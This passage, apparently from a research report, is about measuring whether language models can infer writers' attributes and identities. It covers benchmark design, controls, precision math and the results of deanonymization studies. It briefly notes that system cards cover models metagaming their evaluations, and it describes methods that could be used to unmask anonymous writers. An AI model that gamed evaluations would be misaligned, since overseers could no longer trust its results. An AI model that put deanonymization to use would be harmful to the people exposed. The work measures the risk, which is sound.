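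A third response is to accept that a pseudonym now gives weaker protection and to tell people so. Lermen and colleagues call for reconsidering privacy expectations, platform policies and social norms. The best argument for this is that people who believe they are anonymous reveal more, which makes false confidence dangerous. The EDPB's draft would stop organizations from describing data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The university in the example could instead tell nurses that it will remove their names but that someone who knows their work might recognize them. Some nurses would then say less or refuse to take part, probably starting with those who have the most to fear.

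Some evidence suggests that most people are still hard to find. The test on Google's search records produced very few confirmed matches, and models almost never name authors who have published little. The profiles that Lermen and colleagues tested were probably easier to identify than average ones, but the researchers argue that an attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the people in their tests.

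Even if that is right, the answers would become less reliable. Their agent named the right person for 67% of the Hacker News users and a wrong one for 7.4%. If it named the right person for only a tenth as many careful users, or 6.7%, and still named a wrong one for 7.4%, more than half of its answers would be wrong. This uncertainty gives careful users some protection, but it puts the people who are wrongly named at risk.

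Obscurity protects people much less when someone already has a short list of suspects. A manager who knows that one of 12 employees wrote a complaint needs only 3.6 bits of information to identify the writer, and a single remark about a night shift might supply most of that. A company that wants to keep such complaints anonymous could have someone outside the team summarize them before the manager reads them.

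## How should this ability be measured?

A useful measurement would test several abilities separately and count wrong guesses as carefully as right ones. The most complete plan for this is TruesightBench, a benchmark that *Truesight* proposed in February 2026. Most evidence at the time consisted of striking anecdotes, which show that a model can make an inference but not how often its inferences are correct.

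TruesightBench would have four parts. In the first, a model reads a short text and picks the writer's attributes, such as native language, region or profession, from fixed options. In the second, it picks the writer from a list of candidates. The third repeats both tasks on altered versions of the same texts. The fourth compares results for authors whose writing may be in the training data with results for authors whose writing is not.

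The plan leaves out web search, photos, identifying an author without a list of candidates, and whether a model states its inferences unprompted in ordinary conversation. These all matter for privacy, but a score that combined them would be hard to interpret. A model could score low because it guesses badly or because it often declines to guess.

### What each control rules out

Suppose someone writes "Morning from Leeds!! My manager at Tesco says the rota's sorted , but i reckon it isnt", and a model infers that the writer is British. Several clues could have led it there, and each control removes some of them:

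| Control | The message afterwards | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names | Morning from (place)!! My manager at (company) says the rota's sorted , but i reckon it isnt | A place or company gave the answer away |
| Normalize the format | Morning from Leeds. My manager at Tesco says the rota's sorted, but I reckon it isn't. | Punctuation, capitals or layout gave it away |
| Keep only function words | from my at the but i it | The topic gave it away |
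| Paraphrase | Good morning from Leeds. My supervisor at Tesco claims the schedule is final, though I have doubts. | The wording gave it away |

If the model still answers "British" after masking, it didn't need the city or the supermarket. It could have used "rota" and "reckon".

*Truesight* suggests that if a model stays accurate on all the altered versions, it is using something the controls don't capture. That reasoning works for masked names, but not for paraphrase if the aim is to measure style. Paraphrasing removes most of the style, so a model that does equally well afterwards was probably relying on content. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing would be better evidence that the model uses style.

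A paraphrase also has to change the wording a lot and the meaning very little. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of which papers language models cite, sets numerical limits. On average, at most 5% of the five-word sequences may overlap with the original, the length may change by at most 15%, and a measure of the content has to stay almost the same. The study used several models to write the paraphrases, to check that the results didn't depend on one model's style. A model can still recognize a known paper by its ideas, even when the paraphrase is good.

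Desai and colleagues found that the effect of paraphrasing depends on the kind of text. On their own confidential peer reviews, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two models from about 41% to about 15%, so much of that accuracy had depended on the original wording. On new papers about language technology, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%.

To test how often topic alone could identify an author, they also gave Opus 5.5 a short description of each of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right for 76% of the papers. Much of its success on papers therefore seems to come from linking topics to the researchers who work on them, though 34 papers is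 a small sample.

Masking names can miss revealing details. In the same study, 106 of 1,559 public peer reviews cited the reviewer's own work, and Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those, compared with 17% of the rest. In 24 of the 106, the citation didn't include the reviewer's name, so masking software might have left the clue in place.

### Separating memory of a text from memory of its author

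A model may have seen the test passage in training, or it may have learned about the author from other texts. Testing on unpublished writing, such as Piper's drafts or the ICML reviews, rules out only the first possibility.

TruesightBench would therefore also include recruited participants whose writing has never been in training data. A model can't be expected to name them, but it can estimate their age or match a new text to samples of their writing. If it does these tasks as well for them as for public authors, it probably isn't relying on its memory of particular people.

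Newly published text is an easier control, but only text published after a model's release is certain to be new to it. Desai and colleagues point out that a stated knowledge cutoff generally covers only the first phase of training, and later phases may include newer text. Their recent texts were published after Opus 5.5's release, but Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished collecting them.

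Photo tests need the same precaution. When testers compared how well 24 models could identify where photos were taken, they dropped five pictures because an earlier article had already shown them, according to the journalism network GIJN.

### Has anyone built it?

Nobody seems to have built all of TruesightBench. Its author hadn't started the work, didn't expect to for at least a year, and invited others to help. Researchers have since built parts of it. *AuthBench* (2026) tests 47 neural models and three simpler baselines across languages, genres and text lengths. The models have to attribute texts to authors and decide whether two texts have the same author.

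Desai and colleagues come closest to the full plan because they controlled for exposure in training, paraphrased the texts and varied the amount of reasoning. However, they tested whether models can name authors, not whether models can infer attributes.

When Fable 5.2 was given ICML's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy in naming the writers of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 picked the right name for about 90% of the reviews whose writer was on the list. An author who wants to unmask a reviewer can download such a list, so the result without one understates the risk.

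A test that always includes the true author among the candidates overstates the risk when a real attacker would have to guess who the candidates are. Comparing writing styles can't identify an author who isn't on the attacker's list. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) separately measured how often an agent's own list of likely authors included the true one. In one setting, a list of 20 did so 78.1% of the time, and a list of 100 did so 93.1% of the time.

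### What a model can infer and what it will state

If a test counts a model's refusal to guess a writer's ethnicity as a failure, it measures the model's willingness to answer as well as its ability. Researchers use elicitation methods to try to separate the two. A forced-choice question requires the model to pick one of several options. Where the developer allows it, researchers can also read the probability that the model assigns to each option. *Language Models Model Us* used such probabilities for the Brier scores described earlier.

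Suppose a model is guessing a writer's job and gives nurse a probability of 40%, teacher 30%, engineer 20% and lawyer 10%. If the writer is a teacher, a test that counts only the top answer marks this as an error. But the model gave teacher a higher probability than the 25% of an even guess, a gain of log₂(0.30/0.25), or about 0.26 bits. Averaging such small gains over many texts can reveal an ability that scoring only the top answers would miss.

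Both methods can introduce errors of their own. A model may favor the first option, so researchers should shuffle the options and average the results. Listing the options also helps the model in a way that an open question wouldn't.

Some developers don't provide these probabilities. For their models, researchers can repeat the question many times, as Järviniemi did, or ask the model to state its probabilities, which may differ from the ones behind its answers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares these stated and underlying probabilities in a simulated purchase of diapers. In one version, the model picks a brand and the researchers read the probabilities behind its choice. In the other, the model states how likely it would be to buy each brand.

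An agent's actions can also reveal an inference that it never states. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* describes a method that lists the decisions a task leaves open before examining what the agent did. For a restaurant recommendation, one such decision is which diet to cater to. If the user didn't mention diet and the agent recommends a vegetarian restaurant, the method records a hypothesis that the agent's stored profile includes a vegetarian diet, but draws no conclusion about the user's health or ethics. Listing the decisions in advance makes it harder to read meaning into coincidences.

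Results also depend on the software researchers use to query the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used the coding tool Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. It named the right user for about 31% of the comments it answered through the API. If it had been equally accurate through Claude Code, counting the missing answers as failures would have lowered its score to about 23%. Claude Code can also inflate a score. In an early run on text that the account owner had written, the model quoted the owner's e-mail address in its answer.

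### Why the same method can be 94% or 31% precise

As an earlier example showed, precision depends on how many of the targets have a match at all. Lermen and colleagues express this in a formula:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the share of targets who have a match in the candidate pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of targets with a match whom the attacker identifies correctly. It is the same as recall.
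- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker picks the wrong person.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker picks anyone.

The top of the fraction gives the correct identifications, and the bottom gives all the identifications the attacker makes. Take a method with a TPR of 45%, an FMR of 2% and an FPIR of 1%, and apply it to 10,000 targets:

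| | Half the targets have a match | One in 100 has a match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 2,250 | 45 |
| Wrong person, though a match exists | 100 | 2 |
| Someone picked, though no match exists | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 94% | 31% |

The method is equally good in both columns. In the second, its false identifications of people without a match outnumber its correct identifications two to one, but only because 9,900 of the 10,000 targets have no match.

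A reported accuracy therefore means little unless readers know what share of the targets had a match. In most of Lermen and colleagues' tests, every target had one, so π was 1 and the FPIR had no effect. The method in the example would have a precision of 96% in such a test.

If researchers publish all three rates, readers can insert their own value of π. Lermen and colleagues estimated the rates by running their attack on 5,000 Reddit users with a match and 5,000 without. They couldn't do this for their strongest method because it ranks the proposed matches against one another, so each result depends on who else is in the set.

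Establishing a very low error rate also requires a large test set. To keep 90% precision when one target in 100 has a match, the method in the example would need an FPIR of about 0.03%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing about 10,000 targets without a match and getting no false identifications.

When a model names authors without a list of candidates, π is roughly the share of writers it has learned enough about to name. Of Fable 5.2's more confident answers, 87% were correct, but the texts were public reviews, research papers, published stories and Reddit comments. If an employer pasted in complaints from warehouse staff, few of whom had published anything, answers with the same stated confidence could be wrong much more often.

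### People who can be checked are not the people who hide

To score an identification, researchers need to know who the person is, which is hardest to establish for people who hide their identity well. Every workaround introduces some bias.

Volunteers can confirm their identity and supply facts such as their age, but studies often have only a few of them. The 398 confidential reviews from Desai and colleagues' own circle came from six people. The two most senior wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews, and Opus 5.5 named them 66% of the time, compared with 23% for the other four. The average across all 266 reviews was about 51%. If the senior pair had written 92 of the reviews and the others 174, the average would have been about 38% with the same model. Studies should therefore report how many authors they tested and give results for each author as well as for each text.

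Splitting each account's history in two gives researchers thousands of test cases in which the correct match is certain, and they can vary the number of candidates. The method's weakness is that the account owners weren't trying to keep the halves from being linked. Lermen and colleagues left a year between the halves, which removes shared news and short-term events as clues but doesn't solve this problem.

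Testing on synthetic data avoids exposing real people. For *SynthPAI*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues invented 300 people, each with attributes such as age, sex, income and place of birth. Language models played these people in more than 100 discussion threads and wrote over 7,800 comments. In one comment, a 45-year-old male technology executive writes that Silicon Valley's "bro culture" is real and that he has seen it himself. A model and human reviewers then added more than 4,700 labels for what the comments reveal about their writers.

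Attempts to tell the synthetic comments from real ones succeeded only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4 inferred about 78% of the attributes correctly. Yukhymenko and colleagues give about the same figure for real Reddit profiles, though the original study of those profiles reported 85.5%.

SynthPAI's comments can look real but contain clues less often than real comments do, and a model writing as an executive may rely on stereotypes that another model easily recognizes. Invented people have no staff page or earlier posts elsewhere, so SynthPAI can't test whether a model would identify a real person. It is best suited to comparing how well models infer personal attributes, since anyone can reuse it without harming anyone.

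The most convincing evidence comes from organizations that already know who wrote what, as with the ICML reviews and Google's search records, but outsiders can't repeat these tests.

Even these records don't show what happens when people deliberately disguise themselves. Researchers could study this by paying volunteers to write an anonymous complaint about a real experience and giving them a bonus if no model identifies them.

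### What a report on a new model should contain

A report should compare the model with simple alternatives. For attributes, it should at least compare the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. For authorship, the minimum comparison is with a conventional program that counts function words and punctuation. TruesightBench would also include human readers, to show whether the model can do something a patient person couldn't. Photo tests should report both the median error and the share of guesses within 1 km.

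The report should also compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time, so it understated its ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average confidence of the five models but did very poorly. The report should list confident errors separately because they are the most likely to get an innocent person blamed. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in 5.1%.

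An overall average hides large differences between people. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4% of stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, 50% of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and all of those by people with more. It also did better on longer texts, identifying who wrote 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 over 4,000 words. Reports should break results down by the writer's prominence and the text's length together, because well-known writers may also contribute the longer texts.

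Developers can do this without fame statistics. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to rate how familiar it was with each Reddit username, then compared pairs of accounts in which the model had identified one from a comment but not the other. The identified account had the higher familiarity rating in about 89% of pairs, while the number of recent posts predicted which account the model had identified in only 78%.

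Reports should state how many attempts each model had. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model gave the same name every time for only a third of the comments. It was right in all five runs for 25% of the comments and in at least one run for about 37%. The higher figure would be a misleading measure of accuracy because an attacker wouldn't know which of the five answers to believe.

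Test sets from 2026 also contain a lot of AI-written text. A detector flagged 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Leaving them out raised Opus 5.5's accuracy from 15% to 28%. Both figures are useful, since 15% is the accuracy on reviews as people now submit them and 28% is the accuracy for people who write their own.

Finally, a report should give results with and without web search, and the cost per correct identification, including failed attempts. Results without search show what the model has learned, while results with search are closer to what an attacker could do. The cost indicates whether anyone could afford to identify people across a whole forum.

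System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, already cover some related abilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has sections on metagaming in evaluations and in training, and on first-person fairness, meaning whether a chatbot treats its own users fairly. Other risks appear more prominently. The first safety point in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is the model's cyber capabilities, and Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers alignment risk and cyber evaluations.

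Anthropic published its detailed photo-location results in a separate report on intelligence targeting and weapons. The results include several of the items above, such as two measures of distance, a test without search and a check on photos taken after the training cutoff. Desai and colleagues, a mostly academic team, provide the most detailed figures on naming authors. Their method needs only a text and a published prompt, so developers could run it before every release, but they couldn't use the ICML reviews, which remain confidential.
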